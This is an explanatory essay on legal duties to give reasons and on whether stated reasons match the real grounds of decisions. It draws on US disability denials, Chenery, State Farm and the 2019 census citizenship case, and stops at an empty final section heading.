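# Legal duties to give reasons, and whether stated reasons constrain decisions

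## What a duty to give reasons is and what it would mean for reasons to constrain

A duty to give reasons is a legal requirement that a decision-maker state the grounds for a decision. Benefit agencies owe reasons to people whose claims they refuse, judges owe them to the parties in a case, and lenders owe them to applicants they turn down. Supporters expect the duty to improve decisions and to produce honest accounts of how decision-makers reached them, but a legal system could achieve either without the other.

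A refusal of disability benefits in the United States illustrates the duty to give reasons. *Personalized Disability Explanation in Initial Denials* (2022), a chapter of the Social Security Administration's staff manual, includes a sample explanation for a man who has inspected rugs for 15 years and applies for benefits because of his back, after an operation for a slipped disc. An examiner in a state agency, acting for the federal government, reads the only medical report on file and refuses the claim. In the explanation, the examiner names the doctor's report and the date it arrived, notes no severe muscle weakness or nerve damage, and accepts that the man cannot do heavy work. The examiner concludes that he can still do light work without frequent bending, and that this includes his old job, based on his own description of it.

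The examiner has to write all this because section 205(b)(1) of the Social Security Act, as published by the Social Security Administration, requires an unfavorable disability decision to discuss the evidence and state the reasons "in understandable language". The requirement applies to decisions from July 1, 1981, according to the agency's *DI 26530.001 General* (2000). Earlier claimants could get much less. Those in *Adams v. Harris* (1981), a Fourth Circuit case from Maryland, had lost a second time and received letters that the agency assembled from some 17 stock paragraphs. The agency recorded the specific findings on an internal form that it did not send. Two of the three judges upheld the letters, partly because they thought more detail might mislead a claimant without a lawyer into arguing only the listed points. The third, Judge Winter, wrote that most such claimants learned nothing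 beyond "you lost your case".

The rug inspector generally has 60 days from receiving the letter to ask for a reconsideration, in which someone who took no part in the first decision reviews the whole claim, along with any new evidence. If he loses again, he can go to an administrative law judge, then to the agency's Appeals Council and finally to a federal court, as the Social Security Administration's *Your Right to Question the Decision Made on Your Claim* sets out. The letter helps him see what to dispute. If inspecting rugs in fact meant stooping over them all day, the examiner's conclusion fails, and a former employer could confirm that the job involved stooping. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) describes the European version of the duty, the "principle of motivation", in the same way, saying that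 a citizen who understands a decision can contest it. But those who hear the case at the reconsideration or the hearing decide afresh whether the man is disabled, and do not have to find out what the first examiner was thinking.

### Stated reasons and operative reasons

The *stated reason* is the ground a decision-maker gives, here that the man can still inspect rugs. An *operative reason* is a factor that actually influenced the decision, so that changing it could have changed the outcome. If the examiner would have allowed the claim had the man spent those 15 years moving furniture, then the demands of his old job were an operative reason. The stated reason matches it and is therefore *faithful*.

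Now suppose that the examiner distrusts anyone who complains of back pain. He would have refused the furniture mover too, on the ground that the mover could do some other, lighter work. Under the manual, examiners should not name the other jobs, which makes that ground easy to give. The letter to the rug inspector would be the same, word for word, but it would now contain a *rationalization*, an acceptable reason found for a decision that the examiner reached on other grounds. He may not know he is doing this. Lawyers call a stated reason that hides the real one a *pretext*, and it is a common accusation in discrimination suits.

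Many letters are neither wholly faithful nor false, because a decision can have several operative reasons and the writer may give only some of them. Sometimes the agency wants a letter to be incomplete for the sake of tact. Under the manual, examiners must take care not to upset a claimant who has a mental impairment or does not know the exact nature of his condition, and must use general terms if he is unaware of an impairment.

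A *post hoc reason* is one that a decision-maker first offers after the decision, often in litigation. The term refers only to timing, so a post hoc reason may or may not be true. In January 1994 Westminster City Council refused housing to Andrei Ermakov, writing that he had accommodation in Greece and could reasonably have stayed there. That June, in an affidavit for his court challenge, the council's principal homelessness officer gave fundamentally different reasons. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), the Court of Appeal disallowed the new reasons and held that Ermakov was entitled to have the refusal quashed. According to the case summary *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, the affidavit presented the later reasons as the true ones. If they were, the letter had misstated why the council refused him.

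### Who owes reasons to whom

Agencies in the United States have a fairly limited duty to give reasons by default. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Adjudication*), an agency that denies a written request must give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory. Some statutes, such as the Social Security Act, require more.

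English law places no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, as Dobson (2007) pointed out in *The age of reasons*. The UK Supreme Court started from the same position in a 2017 planning case, but Lord Carnwath added that fairness calls for reasons where the courts need them to scrutinize a decision effectively. Administrative Law Matters' *The Duty to Give Reasons* discusses this passage. Parliament has also imposed many specific duties. For example, a housing authority that decides any issue against a homeless applicant must inform him of its reasons, under a provision quoted in a judgment hosted by The National Archives. Some decisions still require no reasons. Oxford University Press' *Reasons* summarizes a case in which a funding council rated a dental college's research, which affected the college's grants, without explaining the rating, and the court found no ground for requiring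 reasons. A few rules even prohibit giving reasons. A US regulation on applications processed by naval commands, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Notice of action*, forbids officials to include the reason in a notice of disapproval under any circumstances.

Judges owe the parties reasons, but how much they must write depends on the dispute. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), which Dobson recounts, the English Court of Appeal accepted that a judge who simply believes one witness over another may have little to add, but a judge who prefers one expert's analysis must explain why. Private employers in the United States usually owe a rejected applicant no explanation. But if the applicant sues for discrimination and produces some initial evidence, the employer must put forward a lawful reason, which the applicant can attack as a pretext.

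Lenders must give reasons for refusing credit even if nobody sues them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets its credit rules as requiring a lender to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, but not any specific number of them. The bureau cut back other parts of those rules in July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists three major changes, and the duty to give reasons is not among them.

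### Two questions that can have different answers

In the dental college case, in a passage that Dobson quotes, Mr Justice Sedley said that giving reasons may "concentrate the decision-maker's mind on the right questions" and may show the recipient how the decision-maker reached the result. The first is a claim about what people decide, while the second assumes that the written account is true. Sedley himself gave a reason to doubt that assumption when he said that a duty may "demand an appearance of unanimity where there is diversity". For example, five committee members who voted the same way for five different reasons would still have to issue one statement.

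The *outcome question* is whether the duty changes what people decide, compared with the same decisions made without it. The size of that difference is the duty's outcome effect. The *faithfulness question* is whether the reasons people give are the ones that moved them. The table shows how the answer to one question can be yes while the answer to the other is no, using four invented officials in a city office that licenses street stalls. The office used to send refusals without reasons and must now explain each one.

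| | The stated reasons are faithful | The stated reasons are not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **The duty changes outcomes** | Ana used to refuse stalls on a hunch about traffic. Since she has to write down a ground, she checks the traffic counts, and she now licenses stalls on quiet streets. When she refuses, the count decided it and she cites the count. | Ben refuses people he dislikes. He cannot write that, so he now licenses those whose files offer no excuse. He still refuses the others, citing narrow pavements. |
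| **The duty changes no outcome** | Chloe has always refused stalls within ten metres of a fire hydrant and licensed the rest. She still does, and her letters give the distance. | Dev protects his cousin's stall by refusing its competitors. He refuses as many as before, and cites "pedestrian flow", which he can find a problem with on any street. |

Ben's case is a problem for anyone who judges the duty by the honesty of the letters. The reasons in his refusals are all pretexts, yet some people hold licences only because he had to give reasons in writing. Chloe's letters are candid, but the duty has not changed who gets a stall. Her applicants may still benefit, since someone who knows about the hydrant can move the stall and apply again.

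The UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) describes a case in Cornwall similar to Chloe's. The county's council approved 25 affordable homes in the village of Lanner, stating that the scheme complied with a local policy, though the policy allowed only "about 12". The parish council sued. By the time the case reached the Court of Appeal, the county had decided again. This time it conceded that the scheme broke the policy and explained why it was justified anyway, and the homes kept their permission. The better reasons did not change the outcome. But this is only one case, and it compares a bad explanation with a good one, so it cannot show what a council would have done if it did not have to give reasons.

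### What evidence each question needs

The outcome question is how much the duty changes what officials decide. For a given pool of cases, let R₁ be the share that officials refuse under the duty and R₀ the share they would refuse without it. The outcome effect on the refusal rate is R₁ − R₀. Nobody can observe both numbers for the same officials deciding the same cases for the first time, so a researcher who observes one must estimate the other. An experimenter can randomly assign some participants to write reasons and let the rest decide without giving any. Outside the laboratory, when a new rule applies to only some offices, a researcher can compare them with offices that are otherwise alike. Comparing one office before and after the rule gives weaker evidence, because its forms, staff or mix of applicants may also have changed that year.

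Even a good comparison of refusal rates can mislead. Suppose the duty turns ten wrongful refusals in every hundred cases into grants, and ten wrongful grants into refusals. The refusal rates R₁ and R₀ are then equal, although twenty people in a hundred got a different answer. A change in the rate may also not be an improvement. If the duty covers only refusals, a busy official might grant a doubtful claim to avoid writing the letter. Researchers therefore want an independent measure of which decisions were right. Reversals on appeal are a poor measure. Judge Winter noted in *Adams* that about half of the reconsidered disability decisions were reversed after a hearing. That figure covers only people who persisted, many of whom may have brought new evidence, and it doesn't show what fuller letters would have changed.

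To test whether stated reasons are faithful, a researcher has to vary a factor that might have affected the decision and see whether the reasons mention it. The cleanest method is a paired test, which uses two versions of a case that differ in one respect. In a hypothetical test, 100 loan files are each sent to lenders under two surnames. The lenders refuse 60 under one name and 45 under the other, and every refusal letter cites income or debt. Leaving chance aside, the surname decided at least 15 of the 60 refusals, but no letter mentions it. The researcher can identify the letters concerned because they refuse files that were approved under the other name. In a real test, some of these mismatches could be due to chance, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single letter. In a lawsuit over a single decision, the nearest substitute is usually a comparator, a person in a similar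 position whom the decision-maker treated differently. Real people seldom differ in only one respect, so the parties can dispute what the comparison proves.

The same method can test the reason the lender gave. If the letter cites a low income, the researcher raises the income and resubmits the file. A second refusal is inconclusive evidence against the stated reason, because the applicant's debts might have been enough to cause the refusal on their own. Where two grounds are each sufficient for refusal, the researcher has to change both to get a different decision. Paired tests also detect only the factors the researcher varies, so a lender who passes a test on surnames may still be reacting to postcodes.

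Reading published reasons, however many and however carefully, answers neither question. An archive of refusal letters contains only decisions that officials made under the duty, so it offers no comparison with decisions made without it. It also omits the duty's clearest successes, because when Ben gives up on a refusal he cannot justify, he writes no refusal letter. Nor can a reader tell whether the stated reasons are faithful, since a sincere explanation and a rationalization can read the same. The Social Security manual requires each explanation to agree with the code under which the examiner denied the claim, but that check compares two statements by the same agency and cannot show what led to the denial.

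A reader can sometimes spot a mistake, but it is harder to tell what the mistake reveals about the decision. In the Cornwall case, anyone could compare the 25 homes with the limit of about 12. The officer's report, the minutes and the stated reasons all suggested that the planning committee had misread its policy, but the council's evidence in court was that every member had known what the policy said. The Court of Appeal did not let the council rely on evidence that contradicted its written record, but the ruling left open whether the members had actually misread the policy.

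## Why stating reasons might bind a decision-maker, and why it might not

### Commitment to later cases

A reason almost always covers more cases than the decision it supports. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer based an account of constraint on this point in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and illustrated it with everyday examples in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he carries one whenever rain is forecast. Someone who gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa should expect a friend to ask for money for another charity that does the same. He can answer that the charities differ or that he has run out of money, but he has to give some answer.

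Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise. Because other people rely on the reason, a court that gives one takes on a presumptive commitment to follow it in later cases, including cases whose facts the court cannot foresee. A broader reason leaves the court less freedom in those cases, so a court may write narrowly to keep more of it.

A court may not follow its stated reasons in later cases. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce racial restrictions in property deeds, reasoning that court enforcement turns private discrimination into state action. The same reason would have covered racist conditions in wills and property owners' use of trespass law to remove civil rights demonstrators. The Court was unwilling to go that far, and Schauer notes that it avoided mentioning *Shelley* in the demonstrators' cases. Krotoszynski (2022)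 offers a possible explanation. He argues that judges sometimes use doctrines as "makeweights", arguments that add bulk to an opinion but did not persuade the judge who wrote it, and that such doctrines do not bind reliably. If he is right, a court's stated reasons constrain its later decisions better when they are the reasons that actually persuaded it.

Even a decision-maker who sincerely commits to a reason is held to it only if readers can compare decisions. Lawyers read Supreme Court opinions closely and quote them back to the Court. A letter refusing disability benefits goes to one claimant, who never sees what the same examiner wrote to the next. It is also not always good for a reason to bind. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Sherwin accepts Schauer's later warning that the facts of one vivid case can distort a judge's view of future cases, so a reason that suits the first dispute may produce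 worse results afterwards.

### Second thoughts and second readers

Writing reasons may also change the decision at hand. Martin Shapiro, a political scientist, argued in "The Giving Reasons Requirement" (1992) that an administrator who must give reasons is more likely to weigh the arguments before deciding. Mendes, writing on European Union law, similarly counts self-regulation by decision-makers among the duty's functions. Judges say that some judgments "will not write", meaning that the judge reached a conclusion but could not write an opinion to support it. Schauer takes the phrase as a sign that judges commonly reach the conclusion first. But it also suggests that drafting sometimes leads a judge to abandon a conclusion, which is enough to support the claim that writing reasons can change a decision.

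Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, attribute the expected benefit of written reasons to the act of writing and the greater accountability that comes with it. An official who writes a private note for the file faces little added accountability, while one who must defend a decision aloud at a public meeting is accountable without having to write. Experimenters have since tried to separate the two effects.

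Accountability matters most when the reader has power over the writer. Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, points out that superiors, politicians and courts can make life unpleasant for an official who fails to explain himself. Reasons addressed to the public help these overseers too, because a person who receives a bad explanation has an interest in complaining, so the overseers do not have to find every bad decision themselves.

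An official who writes for a powerful reader will give reasons that reader accepts. In Mashaw's example, "my immediate supervisor told me to do so" may satisfy the head of a bureau but not a parliamentary committee or a court. An official who acted on the supervisor's word therefore has to give the court a different reason. The threat of review can discourage bad decisions, but it can also encourage officials to state reasons they did not act on.

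*Reason-Giving in Court Practice* (Cohen, 2012) examines whom judges write for. In 2006, Cohen and a colleague observed ten days of deportation hearings at a French administrative court, and she took part in interviews with seven judges. The judges described two aims: explaining the decision to the claimant and protecting it from reversal by the appeal court. Five combined the two, while two claimed to act on only one. A senior judge repeatedly said that he "over-gave" reasons, which could have been for the claimant or the appeal court. The interviews suggest that fear of reversal affects what judges write, but a judge can add reasons to protect a deportation order on appeal without changing the decision to deport.

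Mashaw thinks accounts like these, which value reasons for their effects, miss a more basic point, which is that officials who coerce people without explanation treat them as objects of state power rather than as citizens who can reason for themselves. This argument could justify a duty to give reasons even if the duty never changed a decision. People seem to want reasons. When Ruth Bader Ginsburg was a federal appeals judge in Washington, her court offered parties an immediate decision if they gave up a written opinion, and she reported that nobody accepted in nearly five years.

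### Hunches and the reasons that follow them

The legal realists, a group of American lawyers active mainly in the 1920s and 1930s, doubted that the reasons in judicial opinions were the ones that decided cases. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that he studied the materials, brooded over the case and waited for a hunch about which side should win, and only then worked out the legal argument. Schauer regards a milder version of this view as conventional wisdom. In that version, judges use opinions to make discretionary choices look as if earlier law had compelled them.

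Hutcheson knew that he was following a hunch, but the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no access to the causes of their own judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. A benefits examiner may be no better at identifying what caused her decision. If so, a duty to be honest will not ensure that her letters give the real reasons for it.

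A further difficulty is that the conclusion people are reaching can change how strong the arguments look to them. In experiments that the legal scholar Dan Simon and the psychologist Keith Holyoak published in 1999, participants rated some general arguments and later met the same arguments in a libel case. As they moved toward a verdict, their ratings shifted to favor the side they were choosing, including on points that had little to do with one another.

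Simon's finding is a stronger objection to the deliberation argument than Hutcheson's hunch is. A judge who starts with a hunch may still find that she cannot write an opinion to support it. But if her view of the evidence has already shifted to fit the conclusion, she will have little trouble writing the opinion, and she will sincerely believe every sentence. A duty to consider the reasons before she leaned either way might work better than one to write them up afterwards.

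Scott Altman argued in a 1990 article, summarized in Schwartzman's *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), that judges who wrongly believe that legal rules settle their cases will behave with more restraint because of that belief. If they looked harder at how they decide, they might lose the belief and make worse decisions.

Richard Wasserstrom replied to the realists in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) by separating how a judge discovers a decision from how she justifies it. If a chemist gets a formula from a dream and then tests it properly, the dream does not count against the result. Likewise, a judge may begin with a hunch, provided that she gives it up when she cannot justify it. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that the law had no influence because the judge began with a hunch. It does not help with the faithfulness question, and it helps with the outcome question only if some hunches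 fail the test. Where a competent lawyer can justify either result, a judge never has to give up a hunch.

### Whether officials must believe their reasons

The French revolutionary statute of August 1790, which Cohen quotes, required each judgment to contain more than a justification: it had to state "the reasons that determined the judge". Modern scholars disagree about whether judges owe the public this much. Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, observes that almost nobody argues for a lack of candor, and that defining candor is the harder problem.

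Schwartzman distinguishes sincerity, which means saying what one believes, from disclosure. In his example, St Athanasius was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away," and rowed past them. He said nothing he thought false, but he misled them by not disclosing who he was.

Under Schwartzman's principle, judges must publish at least one reason that they believe is sufficient to justify the decision, and must not put forward any that they believe is insufficient. They need not disclose all their reasons. Suppose three judges agree on who should win. One of them thinks either of two legal grounds would be enough and prefers the first, but his colleagues accept only the second. He writes the opinion on the second ground and leaves out the first. Schwartzman counts him as sincere because he believes the ground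 he published is sufficient.

The opinion is less clearly faithful. The second ground was an operative reason only for the two colleagues, who would not have agreed without it. The opinion's author would have voted the same way on the first ground alone. A judge can satisfy Schwartzman's principle without reporting what moved him, because the principle concerns what he believes would justify the result. Schwartzman also treats a person who is mistaken about her own beliefs as sincere, so the blind spots that Nisbett and Wilson described would not put a judge in breach of the principle.

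Some writers think judges need not even be sincere. The philosopher Martin Golding, whom Schwartzman quotes, thought it unfortunate when a judge did not believe the reasons he gave, but irrelevant to whether the decision was justified. Schwartzman concedes that an insincere judge may happen to give a sound reason, but answers that judges are more likely to give sufficient reasons when they believe them, and that insincere judges leave the public unable to debate the actual grounds. The second point matters in practice because the rug inspector can produce evidence about stooping, but he cannot rebut a distrust of back pain that the examiner never mentions.

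Other critics argue that too much honesty would reduce public support for courts, or lead judges to write separate opinions when they need to speak together. Schwartzman finds little evidence that sincerity damages relations between judges, though he admits that the practical arguments for sincerity are speculative too. Hageman, in *Judicial candor and extralegal reasoning*, discusses accounts in which Chief Justice John Roberts voted to uphold the Affordable Care Act's insurance mandate out of concern for his own legacy and the Court's. Hageman argues that a judge with such a motive owes only a legal justification. Cohen (2010), in *Sincerity and Reason-Giving*, asks the broader question of when legal decision-makers may lie.

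### When a duty restrains an official who does not care about honesty

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how far review could restrain someone who treats reasons purely as a cost. An official wants to refuse certain licences. A refusal is worth 10 to him and a grant is worth nothing. Under a new duty he must explain each refusal, which costs him 1 in effort, and a court may reverse it, which costs him 20, including the loss of the outcome he wanted. If the file contains a reason that courts accept, the chance of reversal is 0.1. If it does not, the chance is 0.6. His expected net gain from refusing is then:

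- with an acceptable reason: 10 − 1 − (0.1 × 20) = 7
- without one: 10 − 1 − (0.6 × 20) = −3

Assume that before the duty existed, courts had nothing to test and he refused every time. Under the duty, he refuses only when he can find an acceptable reason. If 90% of the files contain one, the duty changes 10% of his decisions. More generally, he refuses whenever the chance of reversal is below (10 − 1) ÷ 20, or 0.45. The table varies one number at a time.

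| Change to the example | Net gain with an acceptable reason | Net gain without one | Decisions the duty changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | −3 | 10% |
| 99% of files contain an acceptable reason | 7 | −3 | 1% |
| 50% of files contain an acceptable reason | 7 | −3 | 50% |
| Writing costs 5 | 3 | −7 | 10% |
| Lax review: the chance of reversal without an acceptable reason is 0.4 | 7 | 1 | 0% |
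| Harsh review: the chance of reversal with an acceptable reason is 0.5 | −1 | −3 | 100% |

Making the letters five times as much work to write has no effect on what this official decides. The range of acceptable reasons matters far more. If the rules let him cite a reason as vague as "pedestrian flow", he can nearly always find an excuse, and the duty hardly affects his decisions. For the duty to work, review must also push the chance of reversal above 0.45 for refusals without an acceptable reason while keeping it below 0.45 for those with one. He ignores courts that are too lax, but if they reverse half of the refusals that have an acceptable reason, he stops refusing anyone, even applicants he should refuse. In practice, a stricter court will also accept fewer kinds of reason.

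The honesty of his letters is harder to judge. When he dislikes an applicant and cites a narrow pavement as an excuse to refuse a stall, the pavement does affect the decision, because he would have granted the licence on a wider one. A paired test that varied only the pavement would therefore support his stated reason without revealing that he was looking for an excuse because he disliked the applicant.

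The example also leaves out the commitment Schauer described. Suppose the city publishes the letters, and citing the narrow pavement today would prevent the official from licensing a friend's stall on an equally narrow street next month. If the friend's licence is worth 10 to him, today's refusal is now worth 7 − 10, or −3, so he grants today's licence even though he had an acceptable reason to refuse it.

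## How courts test the reasons of government agencies

Federal courts in the United States mainly check that an agency gave its reasons when it acted and that those reasons support the decision. They seldom investigate whether the stated reasons were the real ones. The Supreme Court first set aside an agency's decision because its stated reason was a pretext in 2019, and four of the nine justices disagreed with that ruling.

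### Reasons given at the time

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires more of an agency that makes a regulation than of one that refuses a request. After taking public comments, the agency must publish a "concise general statement" of the regulation's basis and purpose. These statements are often no longer concise. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent change to a single number, the federal limit on fine particles in the air. The agency spent three years on it, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. Caputo blames lawsuits for part of this burden.

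Agencies have good cause to state every reason when they make a decision, because they usually cannot add one later. That rule comes from a dispute over a utility company whose managers bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering how to reorganize it. The commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other holders could. It cited court decisions on the duties of people who manage property for others. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal. The commission's lawyers argued that its experience with reorganizations did, but its order had not relied on that experience, so the Court sent the case back. The commission refused again, this time citing its experience, and the Court upheld the refusal in 1947. Justice Jackson complained in dissent that his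 colleagues were approving the same order they had recently struck down.

The main argument for the *Chenery* rule is that Congress gave the choice to the agency, and a court that upheld the order on a ground the agency never considered would be making the choice itself. The rule also seems to require faithful reasons, since under the Court's 1943 wording, which Brandes (2026) quotes in *Record Sufficiency*, courts must judge an agency's order by the grounds on which "the record discloses that its action was based". In practice, courts normally take those grounds from the agency's own account.

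The Supreme Court applied the rule to a cabinet secretary in *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security had ended DACA, a program that protected people from deportation if they had come to the country as children. The acting secretary gave one reason, that the program was unlawful. After a trial court found this explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo that kept the decision and added policy reasons for it. The Court refused to consider the added reasons. As Brandes recounts, an agency may later elaborate on its original reason, but it has to make a new decision if it wants to rely on a different one. The Court then rejected the original explanation because the department had not considered ending work permits while keeping the protection from deportation, or how people had come to rely on the program.

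Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the rule should stop lawyers from inventing reasons in court, not stop a secretary from explaining her own department's policy. The majority answered that challengers should not have to respond to changing reasons, whether lawyers or officials supply them. The rule therefore excludes even true reasons if they come too late. The English court did the same in Ermakov's housing case.

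### Reasons that support the decision

A timely reason must also be good enough. In 1977 the federal government ordered carmakers to fit new cars with passive restraints, meaning airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration dropped the requirement before it took effect. According to the extract from the case in Open Casebook, most of the automatic belts that manufacturers planned to install were easy to detach permanently, so the agency no longer expected the rule to make many more people use restraints.

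In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency could change its mind but had not justified doing so. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, and all nine justices faulted it for not discussing that option. Five also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly, because an automatic belt protects people until someone detaches it.

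Under *State Farm*, a decision is unlawful if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expert judgement. The court usually sends an unlawful decision back to the agency. Courts are not supposed to ask whether they would have made the same choice, and they will uphold an explanation that is less than clear if they can follow the agency's reasoning. The test rules out some excuses, because the agency has to reconcile them with the evidence and account for obvious alternatives.

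The courts' test does not require an agency to disclose everything that influenced its decision. Ronald Reagan became president between the adoption of the car rule and its repeal. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four justices who dissented on the seat belt issue, said that the repeal seemed related to the election, and he saw nothing wrong with that. The majority criticized the agency's engineering arguments but did not fault it for leaving out the politics.

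### The limits on questioning officials

The Supreme Court has discouraged litigants from questioning senior officials under oath to find out why they acted. A trial court had allowed this in the *Morgan* litigation, a long dispute over the fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. Lawyers for the agents questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. When the case reached the Supreme Court for the fourth time, in 1941, Justice Frankfurter wrote that the trial court should never have allowed the questioning. Litigants cannot question a judge about how he reached a judgment, and Frankfurter thought that senior officials deserved the same respect.

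The Court allowed some exceptions in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved funds for a highway through a Memphis park without writing any findings. Congress permitted such funding only if no "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. The Court refused to rely on affidavits that officials prepared for the lawsuit. It told the trial judge to examine everything that had been before the Secretary and, if necessary, to have officials testify. But if an official made findings at the time of the decision, a challenger must make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before officials can be made to testify.

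Officials can therefore protect themselves from questioning by writing down their reasons when they decide. This is a useful incentive for honest officials, but it also encourages dishonest ones to write a plausible explanation early.

### The census citizenship question

In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would include a question about citizenship. No census had asked every household about citizenship since 1950. Ross wrote that the Department of Justice had asked for the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which forbids officials to draw electoral districts that dilute the votes of minorities. Judges in vote-dilution cases need to know how many citizens of voting age live in an area, and the Department of Justice wanted figures for each census block.

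The Census Bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, recommended taking citizenship data from existing government records because it expected a citizenship question to discourage some noncitizens from responding. Government experts predicted that a census with the question would miss about 6.5 million people, according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. Ross objected that the records were missing for more than 10% of the population, and decided to use both the records and the question.

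Eighteen states sued, along with several cities and civil society groups. The documents the government first filed in court were consistent with Ross's account. The government then added a memo in which Ross said he had begun considering the question in early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers argued that the file must be incomplete, and the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

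Chief Justice John Roberts reviewed this evidence in the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Ross began work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the documents suggested that he was then thinking about the Voting Rights Act. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his own task to "find the best rationale". The director first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Justice Department, neither of which enforces the Act. When that failed, he asked staff whether Ross could add the question without a request. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division became interested only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General himself. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting the question, and the Justice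 Department later declined to talk to the Census Bureau about other ways of getting the data.

Roberts did not think any single step was improper. New secretaries often arrive with a policy in mind and look for support. But he concluded from the evidence as a whole that the voting rights explanation, the only one Ross had given, "seems to have been contrived".

Roberts was the only justice who agreed with both halves of the result. The four other conservatives joined him in holding that Ross's decision was reasonable and supported by the evidence. He and the four liberals held that Ross's explanation was not genuine and sent the decision back to the department, although the stated reason would have passed the *State Farm* test if it had been the real one.

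The other justices thought one half or the other was wrong. Justice Breyer, writing for the liberals, would have struck the decision down whether or not it was pretextual, because the evidence indicated that the question would make the citizenship data less accurate. Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, thought the evidence proved at most that Ross had several reasons. He pointed out that a senior Justice Department lawyer had drafted the letter, that five others had reviewed it, and that Ross had changed his plan after hearing from the bureau. He wrote that a suspicious judge could arrange the evidence on a corkboard to make "an eye-catching conspiracy web". Justice Alito thought the judiciary had no authority to "stick its nose into" whether Ross's stated reasons were his real ones.

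Thomas and Roberts disagreed mainly about whether enforcing the Voting Rights Act played any part in Ross's decision to add the citizenship question. The strongest evidence against Ross is that his staff explored adding it without a request from any agency, which suggests he would have gone ahead even if the Justice Department had not wanted the data.

The ruling left Ross free to try again to add the citizenship question with a better explanation, but SCOTUSblog noted that time was short. The government had told the Court it needed to finalize the questionnaire by the end of June, and the Court ruled on June 27. On July 2 the government said it would print the forms without the question. President Trump contradicted this the next day, and his lawyers looked for another justification until he gave up on July 11. He instead ordered other agencies to give the Commerce Department their citizenship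 records, much as the Census Bureau had recommended. The Congressional Research Service (2019) judged that the remaining lawsuits against the question were probably moot.

In this case, the duty to give reasons and the deadline both helped change what the government did. With another year, the department might have written an explanation that the Court would have had to accept, as the SEC did after *Chenery*.

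### Why courts rarely find pretext

Courts usually require strong evidence of bad faith before they let challengers search for more outside the official record. Even in the census case, the majority held that the trial judge had ordered testimony and documents from outside the record too soon. It excused the error only because of what the 12,000 pages later revealed. The challengers had sought those pages after reading the additional memo that Ross filed at the Justice Department's urging. Without that memo, they might never have seen the pages.

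Courts also may not reject a stated reason just because the agency had other, unstated ones. In the census opinion, the Supreme Court accepted that unstated considerations such as politics, public relations and pressure from interest groups routinely influence policy. Thomas argued that a challenger should have to prove that the stated reason played no part in the decision, which he thought would be possible in an "infinitesimally small number of cases". Simon and Holyoak's experiments suggest that an official who wants a policy may well come to believe the respectable argument for it, in which case the stated reason does play some part in the decision.

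The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Judicial Review of Pretextual National Security Rationales* (2026) lists evidence that can help a challenger: unexplained departures from an agency's usual practice, inconsistencies in its record, and public statements by officials that cast doubt on the stated reason. Challengers can find such statements without obtaining internal documents.

Judges can often rule against an agency without accusing anyone of dishonesty, because a court can find that a decision has no basis without settling why the official made it. In 2026 a federal court ruled for the AI company Anthropic after Secretary Pete Hegseth of the Department of War designated it a supply chain risk. According to the *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026), the designation violated the governing statute and was arbitrary and capricious, and the measures against the company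 were "illegal and baseless". The court also found a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Constitutional claims can address motive more directly, because a plaintiff who says that the government punished its speech has to show why the government acted.

These rules rest on the "presumption of regularity", which means that courts assume officials have done their jobs properly unless someone proves otherwise. Some judges may now be less willing to assume this. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* collects findings that bear on the presumption, such as a finding that the federal disaster agency had disobeyed a court order by "covert" rebranding of an indefinite freeze. Many of these findings concern defiance of court orders, so they are only indirect evidence about how honestly agencies explain their policies.

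### Changed positions and harmless errors

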